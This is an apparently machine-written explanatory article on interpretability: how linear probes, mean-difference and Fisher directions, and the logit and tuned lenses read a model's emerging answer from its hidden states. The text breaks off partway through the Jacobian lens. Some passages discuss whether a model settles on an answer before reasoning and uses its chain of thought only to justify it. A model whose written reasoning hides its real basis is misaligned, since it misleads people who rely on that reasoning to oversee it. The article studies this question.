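# Reading a Language Model's Emerging Answer from Its Hidden States: Linear Probes and Answer Directions

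## How a hidden state becomes an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To write an answer, the model picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Each calculation produces thousands of intermediate vectors, which often carry information about an answer that the model has not yet written. Researchers read this information with simple tools: a linear classifier, the difference between two averages, or the model's own output layer. If a researcher can predict the answer from a vector halfway through the calculation, or several hundred words before the answer appears, it is still hard to tell whether the answer was already fixed at that point.

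One question is enough to show the short calculation that turns a vector into an answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five small models whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. It is, because Mbappé is a footballer and "studs up" describes a dangerous tackle. Suppose for now that the prompt asks for one word, yes or no.

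### One pass through the model

The model splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each, called its embedding. In Gaperon-8B, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then go through 32 layers, each with two steps. First, an attention step brings information to a token's position from earlier positions, so the vector at the end of the question can reflect both the name and the tackle. Then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its output to the existing vector.

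Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream. Its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer:

h(l) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(0) is the embedding, and a and m are the outputs of the attention step and the MLP in each layer. A prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states in Gaperon-8B, one per token and layer. The last position matters most for the answer because the model computes the answer's first word there. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final token of the prompt has access to the whole question.

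After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. The common variant of normalisation, RMSNorm, divides the state by the root mean square of its entries. This removes the state's overall length, so doubling every entry leads to the same answer. (RMSNorm then multiplies each entry by a learned weight, which can be folded into the unembedding matrix.) The unembedding matrix holds one vector of weights, u, for each token in the vocabulary. To score the word "yes", the model takes the dot product of the normalised state z with u_yes, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. This score is the logit of "yes". For Gemma 4 E4B, one of Google's open models, *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists 262,144 tokens and states of 2,560 numbers, so the matrix has 671 million weights. Softmax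 then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over the whole vocabulary.

That division looks like a nuisance for anyone who wants to compare only two answers, because it involves every token the model could write. In the comparison it drops out. The logarithm of P(yes) is z · u_yes minus a constant, and the logarithm of P(no) is z · u_no minus the same constant. Subtracting one from the other, as Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) do in *Surrogate Fidelity*, leaves

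log P(yes) − log P(no) = logit(yes) − logit(no) = (u_yes − u_no) · z

So the preference between two one-token answers is exactly linear in the normalised last state, z. It depends only on the component of z along a single direction, u_yes − u_no.

Suppose a hidden state has four numbers, h = (8, −4, 4, 2). Its root mean square is 5, so z = (1.6, −0.8, 0.8, 0.4). Let u_yes = (1, 0, 0, 0) and u_no = (0, −0.5, 0, 0.5). The logits are then 1.6 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no". Their difference equals the dot product of z with the direction u_yes − u_no = (1, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 1. A difference of 1 means odds of e to 1, about 2.7 to 1, so "yes" gets 73% of the probability that the two answers share. A difference of 2 would give it 88%. If the two words together hold 90% of the total probability, a difference of 1 gives "yes" about 66% and "no" about 24%.

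The third entry of the direction is zero, so changing the third entry of the state after normalisation does not affect the difference. Changing it before normalisation has a small effect, because the model divides the state by its length. Setting the entry to zero in h reduces that length from 5 to 4.58, which raises the difference from 1 to 1.09. Chlenski and colleagues separate this indirect effect from the direct one. Because of the indirect effect, claims about what one component of the residual stream contributes need care.

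Some models depart from the formula. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a Google model that passes each final logit through 30 · tanh(logit/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. Logits of 20 and 19 end up 0.67 apart. The cap never changes the order of the answers, but exact linearity holds only before it is applied. Other models make a deeper change and replace the single residual stream with several. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) runs four in parallel and mixes them between layers, so each layer leaves four vectors per token. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), which analyzes this kind of design, points out that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not carry over directly.

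### Before the last layer

The exact readout is not guaranteed to work in the middle of the model, even roughly, although Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure". *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains why. Each layer adds its output to the stream, but it computes that output from the incoming state through non-linear steps. If a researcher adds a vector v to the state at layer 10, the final state does not simply shift by v, because the later layers now compute something different. According to the note, predictions are log-linear in the last layer, but the architecture does not guarantee this for earlier layers.

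Researchers test whether a direction in the middle layers' hidden states separates "yes" from "no", how early it does so, and whether that direction is u_yes − u_no or another one. Some apply the unembedding to middle-layer states, either directly or after a learned correction such as the one Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Others fit a new direction to labelled examples.

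The second approach comes from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of each layer without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer measured.

### Four things a readout may track

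An answer in progress has at least four labels, whereas an image has one. A probe that predicts one of these labels may do so by detecting another correlated with it.

Imagine a model that reasons in writing about the capital of Australia, with Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Canberra as the options. It has written that Sydney is the largest and most famous city, and that another candidate, on the west coast, is. The next word will be "Perth". If someone stopped the model here and demanded an answer, it would give Sydney. If it runs on, it brings up the fact that Parliament once sat in Melbourne, and it concludes with Melbourne. All four targets now have different values at the same token:

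| Target | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | What the dataset marks as right | Canberra |
| Eventual answer | What the model goes on to give | Melbourne |
| Current preference | The probabilities it would give the options if it had to answer now | Mostly Sydney |
| Next token | What it writes next; an "imminent mention" if this names a candidate | Perth |

The example is invented, but each of these gaps occurs in real models. The correct answer and the eventual answer differ whenever the model makes a mistake. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes on the true result of a calculation and could recover it even where the model wrote a wrong one. The paper notes that the hidden state also contains the numbers in the question, so the probe may have learned to do the calculation itself. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han,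 Kim and Jeon, 2026) instead trained a probe on the eventual answers of Qwen3-8B, an open model. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe's output matched the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. The two answers are identical on questions that the model gets right, so a study that keeps only those questions cannot show which one its probe has found. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) separately examines whether the hidden states mark an option as correct and whether they already represent the letter that the model will print.

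Measuring the model's current preference requires intervening in the text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut the model's reasoning off partway, prompted it for its final choice and applied softmax to the logits of the four option letters alone. This method, forced answering, is close to a direct measurement, but the extra prompt gives the model a few more forward passes to combine the information it has, so the result does not reflect any single hidden state. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of models that predict real-world events, forced an answer before any reasoning. That answer matched the one the model most often reached by reasoning freely on 67% of the test questions, and on only 56% of the set for the first quarter of 2026, so the initial preference often differed from the eventual answer.

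The next token is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it is exactly what the last layer's readout predicts. Just before "Perth", the logit for "Perth" is much higher than the logit for "Sydney", although the model would answer Sydney. The formula gives the current preference only at the position where the answer is due. Han and colleagues build their whole study on this problem, because a hidden state just before a candidate's name has to contain the information for writing that name, whichever answer the model later gives.

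### Early in the layers, early in the text

"Early" also has two meanings. It can mean before the last layer. At the position where the answer is due, a probe may find it at layer 20 of 32, before the model has finished computing that token. "Early" can also mean before the model writes its answer. Many prompts ask for a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes out before answering, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn in training to write a long one, separated from the reply by special tags. A probe can then look for the answer at any token in the chain of thought.

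Cox and colleagues ask the model to reason before it answers. Their prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:", and they read the hidden state at that colon, before the first word of the reasoning. Even at the last layer, the unembedding doesn't directly help there, because it scores candidates for the first word of the reasoning, not for the answer. Any direction that works at the colon has to come from examples.

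The two kinds of earliness leave different amounts of computation before the output. If the answer is readable at layer 20 of the answer token, only part of one calculation remains, with no further text in between. If it is readable at the colon, the model still has a whole passage of reasoning to write, and every word of that passage feeds into later calculations and may change the result. For Gemma 2 2B, the smaller of the two Google models in the study, accuracy on the sports questions was 67.2% without a chain of thought and 76.4% with one, so at least nine answers in a hundred differed between the two conditions. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) fitted a separate probe for every layer and every token position in multi-step arithmetic problems to find out whether the answer is present before the chain of thought begins or only emerges during it.

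### When a readout counts as a success

A hidden state has thousands of entries, so a linear classifier can perfectly separate a few hundred examples even when their labels are random. High accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the hidden state encodes the answer. Researchers fit the direction on one set of examples and test it on another. Cox and colleagues used 500 questions for each. The two sets should also differ in content. Kudo and colleagues made sure that no equation appeared in both, since a probe could otherwise score well by recognising equations.

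For two-way answers, the usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If two questions that the model will answer "yes" score 0.9 and 0.4, and two that it will answer "no" score 0.6 and 0.1, then three of the four yes-no pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the sports questions, the best direction for Gemma 2 2B reached 0.924 at the colon. The AUC measures only the ranking, not where to draw the line between "yes" and "no" or how probable "yes" is for any single question.

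With more than two options, most studies report accuracy, which must be compared with a baseline. For four options, the obvious baseline is the 25% expected from random guessing, but this can be too low. Han and colleagues tested whether a probe could read the eventual answer from the prompt alone on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and got 26.6%. Always naming the most common option position would have given 27.6%, so the probe showed no sign of reading the answer. The baseline can also depend on the target. Suppose there are five candidates and a study looks only at moments when the model is about to name a wrong one. A random guess at the eventual answer is right one time in five, but a probe that has only learned to rule out the correct candidate will predict the next one named one time in four.

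## Theory: how a direction is fitted and what its weights mean

In most studies of answer directions, researchers choose a label, a layer and a token position, run the model on a set of questions, and store one hidden state per question. They then fit a direction to some of these states and test it on the others. The fitting method matters because the direction that best predicts an answer can differ from the direction along which the hidden states change with the answer.

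### From questions to a score

Fitting a direction starts with labeling each example. Cox and colleagues use the answer the model eventually gives. Their prompt lists the two answers as options A and B in random order, so they translate each letter back into "yes" or "no" before fitting. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) label each example by whether a reasoning model goes on to call an external tool, such as a function that sets a device's volume. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) label each question by whether the model's answer turns out to be right.

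Sampling can make labels partly random. Cox and colleagues sample at temperature 0.7, so the model sometimes picks a less probable token. The same hidden state can then lead to "yes" in one run and "no" in the next, and no probe can predict which. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so the model always picks its most probable token.

The next choice is which layer and token position to take the hidden states from. Cox and colleagues fit a separate direction at every layer, always at the colon before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues sample every fourth layer at nine positions, from just before the reasoning to the first token after it. They can collect all these states in one pass over the finished text, because each state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. Collecting states still takes much more computing time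 than fitting a direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues spent most of about 160 hours of GPU time on it, while fitting a direction to 10,000 stored states took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

Esakkiraja and colleagues test with five-fold cross-validation. They split the examples into five parts with equal shares of each label, fit on four parts, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. Choosing the layer also requires separate data. Cox and colleagues report the test score of the best layer, so their choice of layer depends on the test questions. With 500 test questions split evenly between the answers, an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.02, so picking the highest of many layers probably inflates the score slightly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoid this by reserving 10,000 questions for choosing the layer.

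### Three ways to fit a direction

The simplest method averages the "yes" states, averages the "no" states and subtracts:

w_MD = μ_yes − μ_no

The mean-difference direction, w_MD, is the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. Cox and colleagues score a new state by the cosine of the angle between it and w_MD. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues subtract the midpoint of the two averages from the state, then take the dot product with w_MD scaled to length 1, so a score of zero lies halfway between the groups. Subtracting the midpoint shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the AUC. Using the cosine can change the ranking because it divides each state's dot product by that state's length.

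Fisher's linear discriminant, from 1936, also uses the variation within each group. The covariance matrix Σ records how strongly each pair of entries varies together around the group average. The direction is

w_F = Σ⁻¹ (μ_yes − μ_no)

This direction maximizes the gap between the two averages relative to the spread within the groups. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which looks for directions that separate true from false statements, explains the inverse covariance matrix as a change of coordinates. The space is rescaled until the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction, and the mean difference is taken there.

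Logistic regression, which Esakkiraja and colleagues use for their probes, starts from the probability of the label:

P(yes | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

A computer adjusts w and b step by step until the training labels are as probable as possible under this formula.

The mean difference and Fisher's direction coincide if the noise is equally strong in every direction. For a given pair of averages, it is enough that the noise along the mean difference is uncorrelated with the noise at right angles to it. Fisher's direction and logistic regression coincide, given unlimited data, if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, as Marks and Tegmark prove. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probability densities then has one squared term in h for each group, and these cancel because the covariance matrix is the same, leaving w_F · h plus a constant. Logistic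 regression fits a function of this form, so it recovers Fisher's weights.

With real data, the methods can give different directions. For states of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. 500 examples cannot determine them, and the estimated matrix has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a constant to its diagonal, and the larger the constant, the closer Fisher's direction comes to the mean difference. Logistic regression also approaches the mean difference when large weights are heavily penalized. Without any penalty, on training data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly, it approaches the separator with the widest margin, which depends only on the few examples closest to the boundary. The direction of a logistic probe can therefore vary considerably with the penalty, which papers do not always report.

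### A large weight on a coordinate without signal

A two-coordinate example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the "yes" states average (1, 0) and the "no" states average (−1, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The first coordinate then contains the answer plus noise, while the second contains only noise, which mostly rises and falls with the noise in the first.

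The mean difference is (2, 0), so this direction uses only the first coordinate. Along that coordinate, the averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1. For normal distributions, the AUC is Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives Φ(1.41), or about 0.92.

To get Fisher's direction, invert the covariance matrix and multiply:

Σ⁻¹ (2, 0) = (2 / 0.36) × (1, −0.8)

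Only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can use (1, −0.8). The gap between the averages is still 2 because they do not differ in the second coordinate. But the variance falls to 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 and the standard deviation to 0.6, so the AUC rises to Φ(2.36), or about 0.99.

A "yes" state at (−0.3, −1.2) has a negative mean-difference score, which puts it on the "no" side. Its second coordinate, −1.2, suggests that noise has also lowered the first, by about 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. Fisher's direction corrects for this noise and gives a score of −0.3 + 0.96 = 0.66, which is on the "yes" side. The second coordinate holds none of the answer, but anyone who took the weights to show where the answer is stored would conclude that it holds nearly as much as the first.

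The correction works only as long as the noise keeps its structure. If the correlation changes in new questions, Fisher's direction can do worse than the plain mean difference:

| Correlation in the test questions | AUC, mean difference | AUC, Fisher's direction fitted at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| −0.8 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. For other datasets they use the plain mean difference.

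### Reading direction and signal direction

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and interpreted the weights as maps of brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a case with two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are 1 and −1, although only the first channel contains the signal. In another example, the best weights are 1 and 2, with the larger weight on the uninformative channel. That channel alone had a correlation of 0.04 with the label, but including it raised the classifier's correlation from 0.83 to 0.92.

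Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, the direction in which the signal moves the data. For hidden states, the filter is a reading direction and the pattern is a signal direction. A reading direction has to pick up the signal and cancel everything else that varies. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out that, in a linear model, the direction of the weight vector depends largely on what it has to cancel. Statisticians call an input that helps only by cancelling noise a suppressor variable.

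Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of all the data, both groups together, converts them into a signal direction. In the two-coordinate example, the mean difference adds 1 to the variance of the first coordinate, and the multiplication turns (1, −0.8) into (1.36, 0), which points along the first coordinate alone. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that for Fisher's discriminant this removes the influence of suppressor variables completely. The result is always proportional to the mean difference, so a researcher who wants the signal direction can compute the mean difference directly.

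Forcing most weights to zero does not solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues show that a filter with few non-zero weights can extract a signal spread over many channels, and that a filter with many non-zero weights can extract a signal present in only one channel. The entries with the largest weights therefore do not reliably show where a model stores its answer. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) recommends interpreting a decoder's accuracy rather than its weights.

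Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe both kinds of direction using the same two quantities. For a direction v of length 1, R² is the squared correlation between the label and the states' scores along v, and V is the total variance of those scores. Fisher's direction maximises R², while the mean difference maximises R² × V and so favours directions in which the states vary a lot. In the two-coordinate example, Fisher's direction has an R² of 0.74 and a variance of 0.83, while the mean difference has an R² of 0.50 and a variance of 2. As variance is given more weight, the best direction approaches the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, which does not depend on the labels.

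Fel and colleagues also found a case where the choice of direction greatly affected accuracy. In their training photos, waterbirds always appeared in front of water and landbirds in front of land. To make a classifier ignore the background, they kept the image model fixed and penalised the classifier for relying on a "background" direction. With Fisher's direction, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. With the mean difference, similar runs scored above 94%. Fisher's direction probably did worse because it lay in coordinates with little variation, so the classifier could still use the background through the others. For language models, Marks and Tegmark report that mean-difference and logistic probes classified about equally well, but that steering along the mean difference usually changed the output more.

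The mean difference also has a weakness, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, even if it is unrelated to the answer. If the implausible sports sentences happened to be longer than the plausible ones, sentence length would be part of the direction. Fel and colleagues' derivation assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used for fitting, which natural question sets rarely guarantee.

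### Better access to the same information

Many studies plot probe accuracy against layer and find that it rises. For predictions of whether a model will answer correctly, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found low AUCs in the early layers and a plateau from about the middle of the network. It is tempting to conclude that the model gains information on the way. In one sense this is impossible. All the hidden states result from a fixed calculation on the prompt, and a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, says that calculation cannot add information. If X is the prompt, Y the label and t any function, then

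I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from knowing the other.

The amount of information about the prompt at a single position can grow from layer to layer, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Before the first layer, the vector at the colon is the same for every question. By the last layer, it holds as much information as the prompt itself, which is the most it can hold. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts lead to different final states at the last token. The result holds with probability one for standard models with randomly drawn starting weights, after any finite number of training steps. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two different prompts with the same state.

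Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the hidden states at one layer. It tries candidate tokens at the first position until one produces the matching state, keeps that token and moves on to the next position. This requires the state at every position. Recovering the text from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), on the same problem, also treats the difficulty as computational, since the states already determine the text.

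The final state at the colon thus determines the whole prompt and everything that follows from it, including the model's eventual answer if it runs at temperature zero. The hidden state then contains information about the answer to every question, so we learn nothing by showing that it does. A probe result is informative because the probe is so simple.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. Let 𝒱 be the set of predictors that an observer may use, for example all linear probes. H_𝒱(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise, −log P(correct label), that any predictor in 𝒱 can reach when it receives X. H_𝒱(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is the difference:

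I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the best prediction made without the hidden state has an average surprise of 1 bit per question. Suppose the best linear probe assigns 90% probability to one answer on each question, and that answer is right nine times in ten. Its average surprise is 0.47 bits, so the hidden state holds 0.53 bits of linearly usable information about the answer. If 𝒱, the set of allowed probes, contained every possible function, this measure would equal ordinary mutual information.

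Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with a known public key. In principle, it contains everything the plain text does, but a reader with limited computing power can predict almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the data processing inequality, because processing adds no information and only makes existing information more usable.

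A simplified version of the sports questions, with only two sports, shows how a layer can do this. One entry of the hidden state is +1 if the player is a footballer and −1 if they play basketball. Another entry codes the sport of the action in the same way. The sentence is plausible if the two entries match, so the "yes" states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the "no" states are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the mean difference is zero. No linear score of these two entries reaches an AUC above 0.5, although together they determine the answer. If the next layer adds a third entry, the product of the first two, that entry is +1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no", and a linear score can reach an AUC of 1.

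In this example the jump reflects computation by the model, since the whole task is to compare the two sports. But it doesn't show what the earlier layer contained. A more powerful probe would have found the answer one layer earlier by multiplying the entries itself, which is why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues kept their probe linear. Even a linear probe can do some of the computation, and researchers use control tasks to estimate how much.

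### Separating random labels

A linear probe can fit a few hundred randomly labelled examples because it has more unknowns than equations to satisfy. It separates 500 examples perfectly if w · h + b equals +1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no", which gives 500 linear equations. If each state h has 4,096 numbers, w and b together contain 4,097 unknowns, so a solution exists whatever the labels are, unless some of the states happen to line up exactly. With the same exception, perfect separation is guaranteed for up to 4,097 examples, and half of all possible labellings can still be separated with 8,194.

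The sports example shows the same effect on a small scale. In two dimensions, no line separates the two matching pairs from the two mismatched ones. If the hidden state had a third entry filled with random numbers, some plane would almost certainly separate the four training examples. That plane would be useless on new examples, which get new random numbers.

The mean difference can also overfit, although it involves no optimisation. Each training example pulls its own group's average slightly towards itself, and in thousands of dimensions these small pulls add up. With 500 states of 4,096 independent random numbers each, and labels assigned by coin flip, the mean difference would still rank the training examples with an AUC above 0.999, but its AUC on new examples would be 0.5. Real hidden states vary mostly in far fewer directions, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

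A direction fitted on a small sample can work on unseen questions if the signal is strong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 examples, and with 2,560 they matched the performance of the full training set of 48,540.

### What a successful probe leaves open

If a probe passes this test and predicts the eventual answers to new questions well above the baseline, then a weighted sum of the state's entries at this layer and position predicts the answer for questions of this kind. This is a finding about the model, because many labels that the prompt fully determines can't be predicted this way. Researchers often want to draw three further conclusions, each of which needs more evidence.

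A probe would predict the answer equally well whether or not the model uses the direction the probe found. Later layers apply their own weights to the hidden state, and those weights may pick up nothing along that direction. For example, the model could compute the answer at another token position and leave a copy at this one that no later step uses. To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers have to change the state and see whether the answer changes with it.

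A fitted probe gives one answer direction among many that can work about as well. In the two-coordinate example, (1, −0.5) and (1, −1) are 18 degrees apart, and both have an AUC of about 0.98 or more. If two coordinates each carried the answer with independent noise, two directions at right angles would work equally well. The training data also leave much of the direction undetermined. With 500 states of 4,096 numbers each, at least 3,596 dimensions are perpendicular to all the states, and adding any vector from these dimensions to the probe changes none of its training scores. The fitting method determines the probe's component in those dimensions.

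The choice of direction also matters when a researcher tries to erase an answer. In the two-coordinate example, a new probe still reaches an AUC of about 0.75 after the component along Fisher's direction is removed. Removing the component along the mean difference leaves only the coordinate without signal, and the AUC drops to 0.5. An attempt to erase an answer may therefore fail only because the researcher removed a reading direction. For questions with more than two possible answers, one direction may not be enough.

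Even when a linear probe can predict the model's eventual answer, it is unclear whether the model has already decided on it. At temperature zero, the prompt fixes the answer before the model processes a single token, and a second copy of the model could predict it perfectly from the text. Nobody would say that the answer had been decided in the prompt, so being predictable is not enough to make something a decision.

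Cox and colleagues found a high AUC at the colon for Gemma 2 2B, which could have several explanations. The model may already have settled on an answer and then use its reasoning only to justify it. It may only lean toward an answer, which it then checks and usually confirms through reasoning. Or the probe may have picked up a feature of the question, such as an obscure player's name, that tends to go with one answer. Cox and colleagues require that a direction for a "pre-committed answer" both predict the answer and influence it, and they add that even both would not be sufficient.

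## Readouts that use the model's own output

A fitted direction depends on the examples and labels a researcher chose, and it may capture information the model never uses to answer. The model's own output layer needs no answer labels because it already turns a hidden state into probabilities for words. Researchers can also apply it where the model would not, either to middle layers to see how a prediction develops within one pass or to unfinished reasoning to see how the preference between answers develops over the text.

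### The logit lens

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist took hidden states from the middle of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and decoded them as if they came from the last layer. The blog post *interpreting GPT* introduced this method as the logit lens:

logit lens at layer l = softmax(U · norm(h(l)))

Here U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. The last hidden state equals h(l) plus everything the later layers add, so the formula treats those additions as zero. To compare two one-word answers, such as "yes" and "no", the logit lens uses the same direction, u_yes − u_no, at every layer.

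For a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the earliest of GPT-2's 48 layers sometimes produced nonsense. Later layers produced words of the right type, then better predictions. After "an aut", for example, an early prediction was "oreceptor" and a later one was "oregressive". By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top.

In one exception, the text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but the word ranked low until the last few layers. Perhaps the middle states at this position held the word in a form that the unembedding could not read, or perhaps a late attention step copied it from the earlier position. The logit lens does not show which explanation is right, and nostalgebraist warned that it shows only some of what the states contain.

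### Correcting for the layer

The logit lens works much less well on several other models. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers its top guess was often the token the model had just read. It also favours certain words whatever the text. Averaged over many texts, its word probabilities for GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

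Part of the error comes from leaving out the later layers. If they add roughly the same large vector to every state, the model's output can depend on it, and a readout without it is off by a constant. The states also change with depth. A few entries have very large variance at some layers but not at others, and the correlations between the remaining entries change gradually from layer to layer. The same information can therefore lie along different directions at layers 10 and 30.

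The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer:

tuned lens at layer l = softmax(U · norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l)))

Training adjusts A and b, but not the model, to minimise the KL divergence between this readout and the model's final output. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Before normalisation, the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores is still linear in the hidden state, but its direction is Aᵀ(u_yes − u_no), where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. This gives each layer its own answer direction without any labelled questions.

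In the earlier example with four entries, u_yes − u_no was (1, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Suppose a middle layer stores the answer in the third entry, and a later layer adds that entry to the first. The logit lens gives the third entry no weight. A tuned lens can learn a matrix that performs the same addition, which changes the direction to (1, 0.5, 1, −0.5).

The drawback of this flexibility is that the tuned lens is itself a trained probe. With states of 4,096 numbers, A has 16.8 million weights. Belrose and colleagues point out that the lens learns from the model's output and not from correct answers, so training does not reward it for learning more than the model has. It could still use a shortcut, such as the obscurity of a player's name, at a layer where the model has not yet compared the player with the action.

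Belrose and colleagues tested whether the model relies on the same information as the tuned lens. They searched layer 18 of Pythia-410M for the directions that most affected the lens, then erased each one from the hidden states and measured how much the model's output changed. The directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is stronger evidence than prediction accuracy alone that the two use the same information, though it concerns next-token predictions in general and not answers to questions.

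### When the output settles

*Darkness Visible* (2026) applied both lenses to 204,800 tokens of text in a 12-layer model. The table gives the share of tokens for which the top guess matched the actual next token:

| State after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Layer 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
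| Layer 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The logit lens understates how much information the early layers contain, but under either method most of the improvement comes in the second half of the layers. The layer at which a guess settles also depends on the word. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" ranked first at layer 0, while in another text "moon" overtook "planet" only at layer 10.

A token that ranks first in a middle layer can lose that rank by the last layer. With the tuned lens, the correct token ranked first at some layer for 47% of tokens but at the last layer for only 39%, so for about 8% of tokens the top guess was correct at an earlier layer and wrong at the last. Belrose and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models prompts with wrongly answered examples. Accuracy peaked in an earlier layer and fell to chance by the last one, as the models followed the bad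 examples.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses the tuned lens to describe the process as guessing followed by refinement. It also cites earlier findings that the top token is often fixed before the last layer, while later layers still adjust its margin over competitors. According to *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), a 2025 study proposed that early layers promote tokens that are probable in general and later layers bring in the context. If so, an early "yes" may mostly reflect how common the word is.

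Answers do not all form at the same layer. Belrose and colleagues counted how many layers Pythia-12B needed before its top guess stopped changing. On all 11 tasks they report, the guess tended to settle at later layers for questions the model had learned late in training, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. A settled guess shows only that the later layers leave the top word unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, describes the logit lens as correlational, not causal.

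### Words that come later

Both lenses predict the next token, so neither is suited to finding the answer at the colon before a chain of thought. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic address this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their Jacobian lens replaces the later layers with an average of their effects:

J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(l, t), over positions t and t′ ≥ t and over prompts

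The derivative measures how a small change to the state at position t shifts the last-layer state at the same or a later position t′. The method averages this derivative over a thousand prompts to get J(l), then applies the usual output layer to J(l) h(l). High-scoring words are those the state tends to make the model write, now or later, across many contexts.

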